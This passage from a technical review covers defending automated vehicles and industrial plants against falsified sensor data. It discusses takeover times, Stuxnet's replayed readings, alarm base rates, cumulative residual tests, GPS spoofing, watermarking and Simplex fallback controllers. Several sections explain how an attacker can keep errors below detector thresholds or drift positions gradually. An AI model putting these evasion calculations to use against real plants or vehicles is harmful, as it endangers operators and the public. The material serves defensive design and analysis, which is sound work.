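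In *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2025) reviewed 100 articles on how drivers take back control from an automated car. They measure takeover time from the car's request to the driver's first deliberate action, such as pressing the brake pedal more than a tenth of the way down. An earlier analysis of 520 cases found an average takeover time of 2.72 seconds, during which the driving system completes 27 to 54 cycles. At 120 km/h, the car covers about 91 metres in that time.

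Drivers were faster in 1,143 takeovers reported by four manufacturers, averaging 1.14 seconds by Liang and colleagues' calculation. Those drivers were probably trained testers who expected to intervene. The slowest drivers can also take much longer than the average. *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction* describes an experiment in which the mean was 3.98 seconds and the slowest driver took 16.30 seconds.

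After first touching a pedal, a driver still needs time to complete the manoeuvre. Experiments often give drivers 7 seconds' warning, but the studies in the review recommend from 5 to 15 seconds. Liang and colleagues calculate that these recommendations leave an average of 6 seconds after the driver has taken over.

Attacks on cooperative perception can leave much less time. In the merging test described earlier, the shared occupancy maps raised a warning 2.1 seconds before the potential collision. That may be enough for automatic braking, but it is shorter than the average takeover time.

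All these takeover times start when the car requests help, and a deceived car may never request it because its data look normal. Requests can come too late even without an attacker. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles* reports tests in which two real vehicles requested help only about half a second before leaving the lane.

Operators have more time at a water plant. If a false reading keeps an inlet open and the water in a tank rises by a centimetre a minute, an operator with 50 centimetres of free space has 50 minutes before the tank overflows. Someone who reviews the records afterwards may have days to find the attack, which is too late to prevent the first accident but perhaps early enough to prevent the next.

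### What Stuxnet showed the operators

Extra time doesn't help an operator whose screen shows that nothing is wrong. The Stuxnet malware attacked the Iranian plant at Natanz, where centrifuges enriched uranium. *To Kill a Centrifuge* (Langner, 2013) combines an analysis of the malware's code with information about the plant, and describes two separate attacks.

The earlier attack raised the gas pressure inside the centrifuges. It recorded 21 seconds of sensor readings, then closed valves to trap the gas while it replayed the recording in a loop. The control-room screens showed normal operation, and any alarm software received the same false readings. The plant's legitimate control program kept running, but its commands no longer reached the valves.

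The later attack, introduced in 2009, changed the speed of the rotors. It first sped them up from 63,000 to 84,600 revolutions per minute for 15 minutes. About a month later it slowed them almost to a stop and sped them up again, which took 50 minutes.

Langner found that Stuxnet suspended the program that updated the speed readings in the controller's memory during this attack, so any display connected to that controller would have kept showing the last normal values. Operators would have expected a constant speed anyway. Many accounts instead say that Stuxnet replayed recorded readings during this attack as well, which would have been a more complicated method.

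The malware could falsify readings but not the sound of the machines. Langner points out that experienced staff in the centrifuge hall could have heard 164 or more centrifuges slow down and speed up if they had taken off their ear protection.

The extent of Stuxnet's damage is uncertain. *Did Stuxnet Take Out 1000 Centrifuges at the Natanz Enrichment Plant?*, from the Institute for Science and International Security, describes a major problem between November 2009 and late January 2010 that directly affected at least 11 cascades (groups of centrifuges). Langner cautions that nobody knows how many controllers Stuxnet infected, and that the plant's troubles could have had another cause.

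That uncertainty also made it harder to recognise the attack afterwards. Up to 10% of the centrifuges broke in a normal year, or up to about 16 in a cascade of 164, so a few extra failures would not have pointed clearly to sabotage. Requiring an operator to approve every valve movement would not have helped either, because the operator would have judged each request by the same false readings.

An attacker can also target the oversight channel, including the operator's controls. Symantec, a security company, found that the pressure attack prevented changes to the valves while it ran.

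### Watching a machine that is usually right

Even with accurate information, people are bad at watching for something that almost never happens. *Autopilot, Mind Wandering, and the Out of the Loop Performance Problem* cites several studies in which people could not sustain efficient attention for hours. Reliable machines make this worse. According to *Automation-Induced Complacency Potential*, people notice more failures when a system fails more often, but they still notice fewer than when they do the task by hand.

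In an experiment reported in *Transparent systems, opaque results*, an automated aid advised participants to manoeuvre left or right. They followed its advice 75.3% of the time when it was correct and 56.6% of the time when it was wrong, so they noticed some of the errors but still followed most of the wrong advice. (The paper's separate figures for left and right, 45.9% and 53.8%, don't quite fit the 56.6% total, since both are lower.) Showing participants the system's reasoning made no significant difference.

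Evidence from road crashes is less controlled but comes from more serious events. *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), a report by the US road safety regulator NHTSA, examined crashes involving Tesla's Autopilot, which requires constant supervision. NHTSA could measure how long the hazard had been visible in 109 frontal crashes. An attentive driver would have had at least five seconds to see it in 59 of them, and more than ten seconds in 19. In 82% of the 135 incidents with data on the driver's response, the driver did not brake or braked less than a second before impact.

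Five seconds is well above the average takeover time, so many of these drivers had time to act but were not paying enough attention. They had still satisfied Tesla's checks on driver engagement, which the company later changed in a recall. In an earlier set of 16 crashes at emergency and roadwork scenes, NHTSA found that Autopilot disengaged less than a second before impact on average. These data don't show how often supervision fails, because they leave out all the cases where a driver noticed the hazard and avoided a crash.

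Other studies are more encouraging. In *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026), members of the public followed an AI aid's wrong advice in 9.0% of trials, and cadets at the US military academy at West Point did so in 3.9%. Both groups rejected correct advice more often than they accepted wrong advice. These percentages appear to cover all trials, including those with correct advice, so they cannot be compared directly with the 56.6% above.

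Expertise may explain some of the difference. *Survey for Categorising Explainable AI Studies Using Data Analysis Task Frameworks* (2025) found nine studies with evidence of over-reliance and four without. All four had recruited experts for tasks similar to their own work, while many of the other nine used paid online participants with no stake in the result. Plant operators are closer to the experts, but experts can become complacent too. An attack on a plant may also be the first its operators have seen.

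### Why most alarms are false

An alarm should relieve the operator of constant watching, but only if it is right often enough to deserve attention. Take the published figures for the occupancy-map defence, which detects 91.5% of attacks and wrongly flags 3% of harmless cases. Suppose, purely for illustration, that one case in 10,000 is an attack. A million cases then contain:

- 100 attacks, of which the detector flags 91.5 on average
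- 999,900 harmless cases, of which it flags 29,997

The share of alarms that are real is

91.5 / (91.5 + 29,997) ≈ 0.003

or about one in 330. An operator who dismissed every alarm without looking would be right 99.7% of the time.

If the detector judged one case a minute, the operator would receive about 43 false alarms a day and one real attack a week. Checking the false alarms at five minutes each would take more than three and a half hours a day. People stop using a warning system that raises this many false alarms. *Trusting the Tool* (2026), summarising earlier research, names false alarms as a frequent cause of disuse.

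Detecting more attacks would barely raise the share of alarms that are real. With perfect detection and the same false-positive rate, about one alarm in 300 would be real. For half the alarms to be real, the false-positive rate would have to fall from 3% to about 0.009%. A second detector with the same error rates could confirm each alarm before it reached the operator. If the two detectors erred independently, about one alarm in 12 would be real, but the pair would miss 16% of attacks, compared with 8.5% for one detector. Independence is also hard to achieve, as the tests of redundant detectors showed.

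Operators should therefore not receive every alarm that a detector raises. An automatic check can deal with most of them, or the machine can take a minor precaution such as slowing down. The operator then handles only the few alarms that are serious and leave enough time for a decision. Warning people earlier does not avoid the problem. Liang and colleagues note that drivers may mistake a very early takeover request for a false alarm.

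### Giving the operator something to check

Human operators are much more useful when the process is slow and they have a source of information the attacker does not control. If the process is too fast for them, designers can sometimes slow it down. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) suggests reducing the speed or scope of a system's decisions to match what its supervisor can handle. A car at 30 km/h travels 23 metres during the average takeover time, a quarter of the distance it would travel at 120 km/h.

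In a water plant, the independent source could be a mechanical gauge on the side of the tank. If the tank has 50 centimetres of free space and the water rises one centimetre a minute, it will overflow in 50 minutes. Reaching and closing the valve takes ten minutes, so somebody must read the gauge at least every 40 minutes. A second screen fed by the same sensor would not provide an independent check.

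Aircraft already carry instruments that can expose some deceptions. *GPS Spoofing Attacks and Pilot Responses Using a Flight Simulator Environment* (Durieux, Taylor and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 30 student pilots in a simulated light aircraft. In one flight, false navigation data on the main display led pilots towards the wrong airport, while a map on a second display still showed the aircraft's true position. In another, the displayed speed fell to zero after take-off. A hurried pilot might blame the engine, but the pilots could check the displayed speed against instruments that did not depend on GPS.

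The map stayed correct only because the researchers could not falsify it in their simulator, and a real attack on GPS might corrupt both displays. The false airspeed is also not very realistic, since aircraft normally measure airspeed from air pressure. Before the flights, the students rated their confidence in GPS at 4.78 out of 6. Professional pilots in an earlier study rated theirs at 5.59, so experience may make pilots less inclined to suspect GPS.

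A remote operator can also use a drone's camera view as an independent check on its GPS. Zhu, Cummings and colleagues (2019) proposed in *Operator Strategy Model Development in UAV Hacking Detection* that operators help detect false signals by working out the drone's location from what they see. Constant checking would exhaust operators, so Elfar, Zhu and colleagues, in *Security-Aware Synthesis of Human-UAV Protocols*, ask for it only from time to time. They treat the problem as a game against an attacker who tries to move the drone off course undetected. The check works only if the attacker has not also falsified the camera's images.

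Operators who find a discrepancy still have to know what to do next. *The inattentional gap in task conditioned AI models* (2026) summarises a 1983 argument known as the ironies of automation. Automation leaves people with the hardest part of the job, handling the unexpected, but takes away the routine work that kept their skills up. A plant that expects its staff to run the pumps by hand in an emergency should have them do so regularly.

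Alarms can be easier to check if they show their evidence. An operator who reads "Inflow exceeds outflow, but the level reading has not changed" knows to check the level gauge, while "Abnormal state, 97%" gives them nothing to test. *Trusting the Tool* summarises research which found that explanations can increase over-reliance, but reduce it when checking the machine's answer is easy compared with doing the task alone. An explanation that is hard to check may therefore do more harm than good. Asking people to decide before they see the machine's advice also reduces over-reliance.

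The system should also be easy for operators to correct. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes an experiment in which 2,784 participants were less likely to correct an AI system's mistakes when doing so took extra effort.

### Setting limits in advance

People can also do their part before the attack, by deciding what the machine may do. Manheim (2018), in *Oversight of Unsafe Systems via Dynamic Safety Envelopes*, starts from the problem that machine learning needs human oversight but often works too fast for it. He compares three ways to limit such a system without approving each decision:

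- A provable envelope is a limit backed by a proof, like the earlier braking rule for a car approaching a stop sign. It gives the strongest guarantee but needs a complete model of the system.
- A circuit breaker is a fixed limit that needs no such model. Financial exchanges use one when they limit how far a price may move. It is simple, but staying within the limit does not prove that the system is safe.
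- A dynamic safety envelope has limits that change with conditions. Software watches for unusual behaviour, and people review it and adjust the limits at their own speed.

Manheim's example of a dynamic envelope is a system that bans social media accounts for spreading propaganda. An attacker could craft messages that teach it to ban innocent users. If software detected a sudden change in the messages, the system could stop, or exclude the new data from its training until someone had reviewed it.

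In a water plant, engineers might let a learned controller run a pump at 40% to 60% of full power. An attacker who completely deceives the controller can push the pump no higher than 60%, provided they cannot reach whatever enforces the limit. If the controller calls for 75% during a storm, the operator can check the gauge and the weather before raising the limit. The operator makes one decision in perhaps half an hour, instead of approving every change in pump speed.

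The limits have to be tight enough to prevent damage and loose enough for real emergencies, and an attacker may try to exploit the operator's ability to adjust them. Someone who fakes the signs of a storm might persuade an operator to raise the pump's limit, so the operator needs the independent gauge here as well. Slow manipulation might never look unusual enough to prompt a review. Manheim called his proposal a stop-gap and wrote in 2018 that he knew of no such system.

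## Which runtime checks catch inputs that fool the model?

An operator who compares a screen with a mechanical gauge checks the system's data against something the attacker does not control. Software can make similar comparisons every minute, or many times a second. The learned monitors described earlier compare new readings with patterns from past data. Other checks use the laws of physics or compare one sensor with another, so an input that fools the learned component does not necessarily fool these checks.

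### Predicting the next reading

The water level in a tank follows a simple equation:

new level = old level + (inflow − outflow) / area of the base

where the flows are the volumes that enter and leave between two readings. In 2016, Urbina, Giraldo and colleagues, in *Limiting the Impact of Stealthy Attacks on Industrial Control Systems*, used this equation to check the readings in a room-sized water treatment plant. The residual is the reported level minus the predicted one.

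The simplest test raises an alarm when a single residual is too large. A cumulative test, known as CUSUM, also keeps a running total of smaller ones:

*S*(*k*+1) = max(0, *S*(*k*) + |*r*(*k*)| − *b*)

Here *r*(*k*) is the residual at step *k*, and *S* starts at zero. Engineers set the tolerance *b* a little above the usual size of the residuals, so *S* stays near zero in normal operation. The test raises an alarm when *S* passes a threshold.

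Suppose a tank's sensor sends one reading a minute, *b* is 0.5 cm and the threshold is 3 cm. Normal residuals average 0.2 cm. An attacker makes every reading 1.5 cm lower than predicted. A test that flags only single residuals above 3 cm never raises an alarm. In the cumulative test, *S* grows by 1 cm a minute and passes the threshold in the fourth minute.

Urbina and colleagues compared the two kinds of test in their plant. The attacker reported that a tank was filling more slowly than it was, to keep the inlet open until the tank overflowed. Across 20 undetected attacks averaging 40 minutes, the single-reading test allowed large spills unless its limit was so tight that it caused many false alarms. The cumulative test prevented spills at a setting that gave one false alarm every 170 minutes.

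The researchers considered the false-alarm rate tolerable, but it means about eight false alarms a day from one tank. The estimate is rough because it comes from only eight hours of normal operation.

The same test can monitor a power grid. *Unmasking Stealthy Attacks on Nonlinear DAE Models of Power Grids* (2025) describes a version with a separate tolerance and threshold for each measurement, which helps it detect an error confined to one place. But accumulating residuals cannot expose the attack on grid estimates described earlier, because that attack doesn't change them.

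### An error within the tolerance

Suppose the tank has a base of 10 square metres. Each minute 150 litres flow in and 100 flow out, so the level rises by 0.5 cm. The attacker reports a rise of only 0.1 cm. The residual is 0.4 cm in size, which is less than *b*, so *S* stays at zero.

The next prediction starts from the false report, so the next residual does not include the error already in that report. After an hour, the water has risen 30 cm but the reports show a rise of 6 cm, and the check has not raised an alarm about the 24 cm error.

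An attacker who knows the settings can do slightly better by using up the 3 cm threshold at the start and then adding exactly 0.5 cm a minute. After an hour the error would be 3 + 60 × 0.5 = 33 cm, whereas it could reach 180 cm under the 3 cm single-reading test. The cumulative test therefore limits the damage but does not prevent it. Reducing *b* to 0.25 cm would lower the maximum to 18 cm, but would cause more false alarms because normal residuals average 0.2 cm.

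A better remedy is to let the prediction run on instead of restarting it every minute. Independent flow meters recorded a net inflow of 3,000 litres during the hour, enough to raise the level by 30 cm, so the reported rise of 6 cm cannot be right. If the meters are accurate to 1%, their error explains at most 1.5 cm of the 24 cm gap. An alarm set to sound at a 3 cm gap would go off after about eight minutes.

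But small errors in the flow meters also accumulate. An error of 1.5 cm an hour becomes 36 cm in a day, so the calculation has to restart from time to time. If it restarts every hour from the reported level, an attacker who stays just below 3 cm an hour can still add up to 72 cm of error in a day. It should restart from a reading outside the attacker's control, such as the mechanical gauge. The flow meters have to be outside the attacker's control too, since an attacker could otherwise make false flows agree with false levels.

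Another remedy is to check the signs of the residuals. Without an attack, residuals should be positive about as often as negative, and ten in a row with the same sign would occur by chance only about once in 500 tries. *Model-based Randomness Monitor for Stealthy Sensor Attacks* (2020) adds such tests to the usual alarms, so an attacker can no longer push steadily in one direction undetected.

A knowledgeable attacker could still mix positive and negative errors. In every ten minutes, three reports might be 1.6 cm too low and seven a tiny fraction too high. A test that ranks the errors by size would give the three large ones a total of 10 + 9 + 8 = 27 and the seven small ones a total of 28, which looks balanced. The reported level would still fall almost 5 cm behind the true level. A test of how widely the residuals vary might expose this pattern, but the attacker could adapt to that test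 too.

### Physical invariants for vehicles

The tank equation is a physical invariant, which Akowuah and Kong define as a property that always holds in a physical system. Vehicles have invariants too. A quadcopter's rotor speeds determine the forces on it, so software can use the motor commands to predict how the drone should move.

*SAVIOR* (Quinonez, Giraldo and colleagues, 2020) describes a check based on this principle. For a drone, the check uses the motor commands and the readings from the gyroscope, accelerometer, magnetometer and GPS. Twelve equations describe the drone's position, speed, angles and rotation. Engineers use recorded flights to estimate, just once, constants such as the drone's mass and the thrust of its rotors. The software then predicts each sensor reading and applies a cumulative test to the difference between the predicted and actual values.

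In tests, SAVIOR detected almost all simple attacks, with a false-positive rate below 2%. It flagged a GPS attack on a drone after 0.2 seconds and false camera images on a small self-driving car after 0.1 seconds. The check used about 5% of the drone's processor time.

The researchers compared SAVIOR with the method from *Detecting Attacks Against Robotic Vehicles*, which uses linear equations and resets its error total after a fixed period. That method detected almost all the attacks only when its false-positive rate was about 40%.

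The linear equations explain part of this difference. A drone that tilts by an angle θ while holding its height accelerates sideways at *g* × tan θ, where *g* is the acceleration due to gravity, but a linear model uses *g* × θ. The two values differ by only 0.002 metres per second squared at a tilt of 5 degrees, but by about 0.5 at 30 degrees. A detector that uses the linear model has to tolerate errors of that size to avoid false alarms in sharp turns, and an attacker can exploit the same tolerance in gentle flight.

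The researchers also tested an attacker who knew each detector's threshold and kept the error just below it. Under the older method, a false altitude signal lasting 20 seconds raised no alarm and made the drone crash. Under SAVIOR, the same kind of attack also went undetected, but it changed the altitude only slightly, and the drone recovered when the attack ended. A longer attack might have done more harm.

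SAVIOR's equations assume still air, and simulated gusts caused false alarms. The real drone was flown without significant wind, so the rate of under 2% probably does not apply in gusty weather. Adding a wind sensor reduced the false alarms in simulation, but it would also give an attacker another sensor to falsify. SAVIOR offers no protection if the attacker can falsify every sensor and motor signal at once.

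### False positions from satellites

Satellite-navigation spoofing means broadcasting false signals that make a receiver calculate the wrong position. The real signals are weak by the time they reach the ground or an aircraft. A spoofer typically jams them first, then transmits stronger false ones.

This attack is common outside the laboratory. OBOZ.UA's *Цифровая ловушка*, a Russian-language summary of reporting by The Telegraph, describes a recent case in which spoofing made an aircraft over Poland appear to be in Lima, the capital of Peru. It gives these counts of spoofed flights on a single day in each year:

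| Date | Spoofed flights |
|---|---|
| 1 August 2023 | 27 |
| 1 August 2024 | 1,394 |
| 1 August 2025 | 806 |
| 1 August 2026 | 1,444 |

Most of this spoofing is a side effect of military defences against cheap drones, not an attempt to harm passengers. It can still affect several systems at once, because an airliner's clocks and its ground-collision warning also use GPS.

GPS spoofing also affects ships. RNTF's *367,000-Ship Study, 22 GPS Spoofing Hot Spots* (2026) reports on a Georgia Tech study and mentions the MSC Antonia, which ran aground off Jeddah in May 2025. The mention does not establish that false signals caused the grounding.

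The usual check compares the satellite position with data from inertial sensors, which measure acceleration and rotation without an outside signal. Software adds up these measurements to calculate how far the vehicle has moved. An apparent jump of more than 11,000 kilometres from Poland to Peru is easy to reject, but OBOZ.UA notes that most false positions are near the real one.

A small, gradual shift is much harder to detect because inertial errors grow with time. A constant acceleration error *a* produces a position error of ½*at*² after *t* seconds. If *a* is 0.01 metres per second squared, the position error is 18 metres after one minute and 1,800 metres after ten. Aircraft sensors are much more accurate than this, but their errors also grow. A spoofer who moves the false position slowly enough can keep its difference from the inertial estimate within the expected error.

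Self-driving cars usually combine satellite, inertial and other position data in one estimate, and give more weight to whichever source seems more certain. With the standard formula, the weight given to the satellite position is

*P*² / (*P*² + *R*²)

where *P* is the uncertainty of the car's own estimate and *R* is that of the satellite position. If *P* is 0.1 metres and *R* is 1 metre, the satellite position gets a weight of about 1%. If the car becomes less certain and *P* rises to 1 metre, the weight rises to 50%. A false position 2 metres to the side then moves the estimate by 1 metre instead of 2 centimetres.

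In *Drift with Devil*, Shen, Won and colleagues (2020) found ways to spoof such combined estimates, which engineers had generally expected to defeat spoofing in practice. Their attack settings achieved each of two goals more than 80% of the time on average, after at most half a day of preparation.

These rates measure how often the attacker succeeded, not how often a separate alarm detected the attack. SAVIOR detected a simple GPS attack in 0.2 seconds, which shows that comparing GPS with other sensors can work. Its paper gives no separate false-positive rate for GPS, and the result is little evidence of how the check would handle a slow attack designed around the car's own method of combining data.

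### Agreement in time

Two sensors can both report accurate data and still mislead a car if one report arrives late. If the gap to the car ahead is closing at 20 metres per second and an attacker delays the LiDAR data by 0.2 seconds, the LiDAR shows that car 4 metres farther away than the current camera image does.

*Toward Trustworthy Autonomous Cyber-Physical Systems* (2026), from Virginia Tech, presents an attack of this kind, called DejaVu, and a defence called Aion. Aion compares how the scene changes in each sensor's data. It uses dynamic time warping, which stretches or shifts one sequence until it best matches another. If a car appears in the camera data at frame 10 and in the LiDAR data at frame 12, and other events show the same gap, the LiDAR is probably two frames late.

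The work describes Aion as effective and light on computing, but without a detection rate and a false-positive rate, that claim is hard to compare with SAVIOR's results. An attacker who delayed both sensors equally would presumably leave them in agreement, as would the simulated phantom objects that Khan and Hasan inserted into camera and LiDAR data at the same time. Checking each reading's age against a trusted clock would address the equal delay but not the phantoms.

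### Secret test signals

A replay attack defeats many comparisons because every recorded reading was once true. In 2009, Yilin Mo and Bruno Sinopoli proposed adding a small random signal to the control commands, a technique now called physical watermarking. The defender then checks whether the sensor readings respond to that signal, which old recordings fail to do because they contain the response to an earlier one.

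In the tank, the controller could adjust the flow so that the level rises by an extra 0.1 cm in some minutes and by 0.1 cm less in others, chosen at random. The check takes two inputs: the secret signal *w*, which is +0.1 or −0.1, and *d*, the difference between the reported change in level and the change expected without the signal. It then calculates

average of *w* × *d*

The average is about 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.01 if the readings are live, because *d* contains the signal, and about zero if they are a replay, because *d* is then unrelated to the current signal. An alarm can sound when the average falls below 0.005.

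Random variation makes this slow. If *d* also varies by about 0.25 cm from minute to minute for other reasons, a test lasting 100 minutes would detect about 97% of replays and give a false alarm about 2% of the time. These rates are calculated for an ideal case, not measured in a plant. Doubling the signal would shorten the test to about 25 minutes but disturb the process more. Frequent switching can also damage equipment. Urbina and colleagues avoided one kind of attack test on their plant because its rapid switching would have damaged the pumps.

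A secret test signal does not expose an attacker who adds a steady error to live readings, because those readings still respond to the signal. An attacker who can read the commands can also calculate the right response and add it to the false data. A test signal might have exposed the recording that Stuxnet replayed, but the malware ran inside the controller, where it could have read any signal the controller sent. The defender would have to add the signal and check the response on equipment outside the attacker's reach.

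### When the attacker knows the check

Attackers can evade each of these checks, so tests that use only simple attacks can make a check look much better than it is. Urbina and colleagues demonstrated this with the pH control in their water plant, which adds acid when the pH rises above 7.05 and stops when it falls below 6.95. If the pH drops below 5, the acid can damage the filters and pipes.

They first built a simple linear model of the process and attacked the plant in several ways. In one attack, false high pH readings kept the acid pump running. In another, the pump stayed on after commands to switch off but reported that it was off. The cumulative test detected every attack they tried.

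They then assumed an attacker who knew the model, the test and the threshold, and who chose the most harmful false readings that would not cause an alarm. This time, the attacker could bring the pH below 5 in less than three minutes, even against a more detailed linear model. The best non-linear model delayed this to more than five minutes because it followed the real chemistry more closely, so the attacker could not falsify the readings as much without causing an alarm. It still could not keep the pH safe indefinitely.

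Urbina and colleagues measure how far this attacker can move the process in a given time without raising an alarm, and compare this with the average time between false alarms. The detection rate can't be used to compare defences here, because it is zero by definition for this attacker. Of two detectors that give equally few false alarms, the better one allows less damage. In the tank example, the attacker can move the level by up to 33 cm an hour without triggering the cumulative test, and the designer can use this figure to work out whether an operator would have time to intervene.

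This kind of test assumes more knowledge than many attackers have, but its result does not depend on keeping the settings secret. Engineers can also use it to choose models and settings before an attack on the plant.

### Training detectors against attackers

An automated attacker can help improve a detector as well as test it. *Developing a Strong CPS Defender* (Hu, Poskitt and colleagues, 2025) describes a system called Evo-Defender, in which one program searches for false readings, commands or settings that would push a machine towards its safety limits. The program favours attacks unlike those it has already tried. A neural network tries to detect each attack. When the network misses one or raises a false alarm, it trains on that case and a small selection of older ones, so that it retains what it learned earlier.

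The researchers used a simulated chemical plant and a real robotic arm that stacks plastic blocks. The table gives results for attacks that were not in the training data. The other detectors were three neural networks that predict readings and raise an alarm when the predictions are wrong.

| Test | Detector | Attacks detected | Runs with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chemical plant | Evo-Defender | 86.4% | 6.8% |
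| Chemical plant | Other detectors | 100% | 35–37% |
| Robotic arm | Evo-Defender | 86.4% | 0% |
| Robotic arm | Other detectors | 11–32% | 0% |

On the chemical plant, the other detectors caught every attack but gave false alarms in more than a third of runs. They missed most attacks on the robotic arm, where most readings are either on or off. Evo-Defender did reasonably well on both, although the robotic-arm result comes from only 44 attacks.

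The test was easier than it might appear because the same program generated the training and test attacks, and the test attacks were not designed to evade the finished detector. Hu and colleagues acknowledge that their attacks may not cover everything an intelligent attacker would try. The 86.4% therefore measures how well the detector handles new examples from a familiar source, not how much damage an attacker who knew the detector could do.

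Work published in 2026 uses similar ideas. VehiGAN, part of the Virginia Tech research, checks messages between vehicles using a generative adversarial network, in which one model learns to produce realistic false data while another learns to tell it from real data. The retraining of plant monitors by Pasikhani and colleagues, described earlier, is another example.

Detectors that keep learning while in use may also be vulnerable to the slow poisoning described earlier. In *Adaptive Anomaly Detection for Identifying Attacks in Cyber-Physical Systems*, Moriano, Hespeler and colleagues (2024) reviewed 65 papers on detectors that adapt to new data and noted that an attacker can exploit a small permitted error and increase it step by step. The tank's flow balance is not learned from the readings, so it could serve as a fixed limit on what such a detector learns to accept.

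## How can a system stay safe after it has been deceived?

Every runtime check misses some attacks, and some attacks do their damage before a check detects them. Designers can therefore assume that the learned component will sometimes be wrong and limit what the machine can do when it is.

### A simpler controller in reserve

The Simplex architecture, which dates from 1994, pairs a capable controller that nobody can fully verify with a simple one that engineers can. Its original purpose was to let engineers try out new controllers on dangerous machinery without causing an accident. It has three parts:

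- The main controller, now often a neural network, runs the machine most of the time.
- The fallback controller does just enough to keep the machine safe, such as slowing it down or bringing it to a halt.
- The monitor checks the state of the machine many times a second and decides which controller's commands reach the motors.

Engineers first work out the fallback controller's recoverable region, which is the set of states from which it can still bring the machine back to safety. The monitor must switch to the fallback before the machine leaves that region. The monitor returns control to the main controller only when the machine is well inside the region again, because otherwise the two controllers might alternate rapidly and make the machine unstable.

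Nesti, Salamini and colleagues (2026), in *The use of the Simplex architecture to enhance safety*, tested this on a Furuta pendulum, a rod on the end of a horizontal arm. A motor turns the arm to keep the rod balanced upright. A small neural network did the balancing, with a conventional controller as the fallback. The state *x* consisted of four numbers, the angles of the rod and the arm and the speeds at which they were changing. The monitor combined them into one:

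instability = *x*ᵀ*Px*

*P* is a table of weights that the researchers calculated for the fallback. The result is a weighted sum of the squares and products of the four numbers. This sum is 0 at perfect balance and 1 at the edge of the region they had estimated to be recoverable. The monitor switched to the fallback at 1 and returned to the network below 0.1. Because the measure depends on squares, 0.1 is about 32% of the way from perfect balance to the edge (√0.1 ≈ 0.32). When a strong push unbalanced the pendulum, the fallback steadied it and the network then resumed control.

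The researchers tested the edge of the region in simulation, varying the model's parameters by 5%. The fallback recovered the pendulum from every state they sampled, though they acknowledge that sampling cannot guarantee it always will. They also note that the monitor should check both the current state and the predicted next one, because a single bad command could move the pendulum from inside the region to a state the fallback cannot recover from. They left out the check on the next state, partly because the computer had little time to spare and partly because the problem never arose in their experiments, but an attacker who controlled the network's output would look for such a command.

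### A monitor with its own sensor

The monitor can switch in time only if it knows the true state. Suppose a car travels at 20 metres per second (72 km/h), takes half a second to react and then brakes at 6 m/s². The distance it needs to stop is

20 × 0.5 + 20² / (2 × 6) = 10 + 33.3 ≈ 43 metres

The monitor should therefore start braking when an obstacle is still at least 43 metres away. Now suppose an attacker hides the obstacle until it is 30 metres away. If the monitor uses the same false perception as the main controller, it has no reason to switch before then. The car covers 10 metres before the brakes act, which leaves 20 metres for braking, and it hits the obstacle at

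√(20² − 2 × 6 × 20) ≈ 12.6 metres per second

or about 46 km/h. The braking rule was correct, but the monitor applied it too late.

In their second experiment, Nesti and colleagues used a small wheeled rover that drove along a corridor, and they gave the monitor separate sensing. The monitor used distances from a LiDAR and never the camera, so a misleading sign or sticker could not affect it. It also didn't need to recognise an object to stop for it, so a printed cone like the one Cao and colleagues used to fool LiDAR detectors should still register as an obstacle.

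The separation was incomplete, however, because the rover's neural network steered by the same LiDAR distances that the monitor used. False laser points could therefore have deceived both. Nesti and colleagues accept that sensor spoofing could hide an obstacle from the monitor, but they did not test such an attack.

### Keeping the neural network away from the brakes

A separate sensor is of little use if an attacker who breaks into the neural network's software can also alter the monitor. Neural networks usually run on a large general-purpose operating system with many third-party libraries, any of which may contain a flaw.

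The rover's designers divided one computer into two virtual machines using a hypervisor, a small program that controls which processors, memory and devices each may use. The neural network ran on one side, with the camera and an internet connection. The other, safe side had no internet connection and contained the LiDAR, the monitor, the fallback and control of the motors. The neural network could only write its requested speed and direction to shared memory, where the safe side could read and overrule them.

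The monitor limited the rover to 1.5 metres per second near an obstacle, 1 metre per second when it was closer, and then a complete stop. The researchers tested these limits in three ways:

- They commanded the rover to drive at a wall at close to its top speed of 3 metres per second. The limits slowed it in steps, and it stopped in time.
- They threw a cardboard box in front of it. The monitor ordered a stop within a tenth of a second, the time the LiDAR takes for one scan.
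- They simulated an attack that doubled the network's speed commands, to as much as 2 metres per second. The rover completed its 20-metre course without an emergency stop, because the monitor reduced its speed near the walls.

The isolation added little delay. More than 99% of messages between the two sides made the round trip in 10 microseconds or less. The pendulum's network came close to its deadline, with the slowest response taking 3.98 of the 4 milliseconds available. The pendulum's monitor also checked for late responses, so that the fallback could take over if the network missed the deadline. The safe side needed one of the computer's four processor cores for the pendulum and two for the rover.

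The simulated attack was mild, since it changed only the size of the speed commands, but it exposed a weak assumption behind the safety distances. The researchers had set smaller distances at the sides, because larger ones would have stopped the rover constantly in a corridor two metres wide. They justified this partly by the network's maximum speed of 1 metre per second, a limit the attack removed. The full-speed test covered only obstacles straight ahead. Three of the seven authors have ties to the company that makes the hypervisor, so an independent test would be useful.

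Engineers can add a similar safeguard to an existing vehicle. In *Physics, Cyber-systems & Machine Learning*, Mertoguno, Briskin and colleagues describe an extra control unit with no outside connection. It uses the raw sensor data to calculate what the original controller should be doing, then compares that with what the controller is actually doing. The paper reports that such units have detected attacks on sensors, controllers and motors, but gives no detection rates.

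### When the attacker wants the fallback

An attacker can also exploit the fallback by making the monitor switch to it when nothing is wrong. Nesti and colleagues treat a false obstacle as reducing performance but not safety. That assumption is reasonable for a rover in an empty corridor but not for a car in traffic.

Suppose a car travelling at 20 metres per second brakes fully for a false obstacle. A driver following 30 metres behind at the same speed, with equally good brakes, has 1.5 seconds (30 / 20) to start braking. A driver who takes two seconds will hit the stopped car at about 11 metres per second, or 39 km/h.

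Repeated false obstacles can also stop a machine from doing its job. The rover needed a person to acknowledge each emergency stop before it could continue, so an attacker who caused one every minute could have kept it almost motionless. Stopping can itself be dangerous, for example when a car stops on a level crossing.

The monitor can avoid some of these stops by checking the obstacle with another sensor before braking. If an obstacle appears 80 metres ahead, the car in the example can travel almost 37 metres before it has to start braking. That leaves 1.8 seconds, or about 18 LiDAR scans, for the check while the car eases off the accelerator. If the obstacle first appears at 30 metres, there is no time to check. Braking is probably still better in that case, since hitting a real obstacle at 72 km/h is worse than being struck from behind at 39 km/h. The attacker can therefore still force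 some stops, but only by placing the false obstacle close to the car, which Zhang, Luo and colleagues found harder to do.

### Slowing down before stopping

Reducing a machine's function gradually makes both problems smaller. A car can keep its speed low enough to stop within the distance *R* that its most trusted sensor covers. With a reaction time *t* and braking *b*, the highest safe speed is

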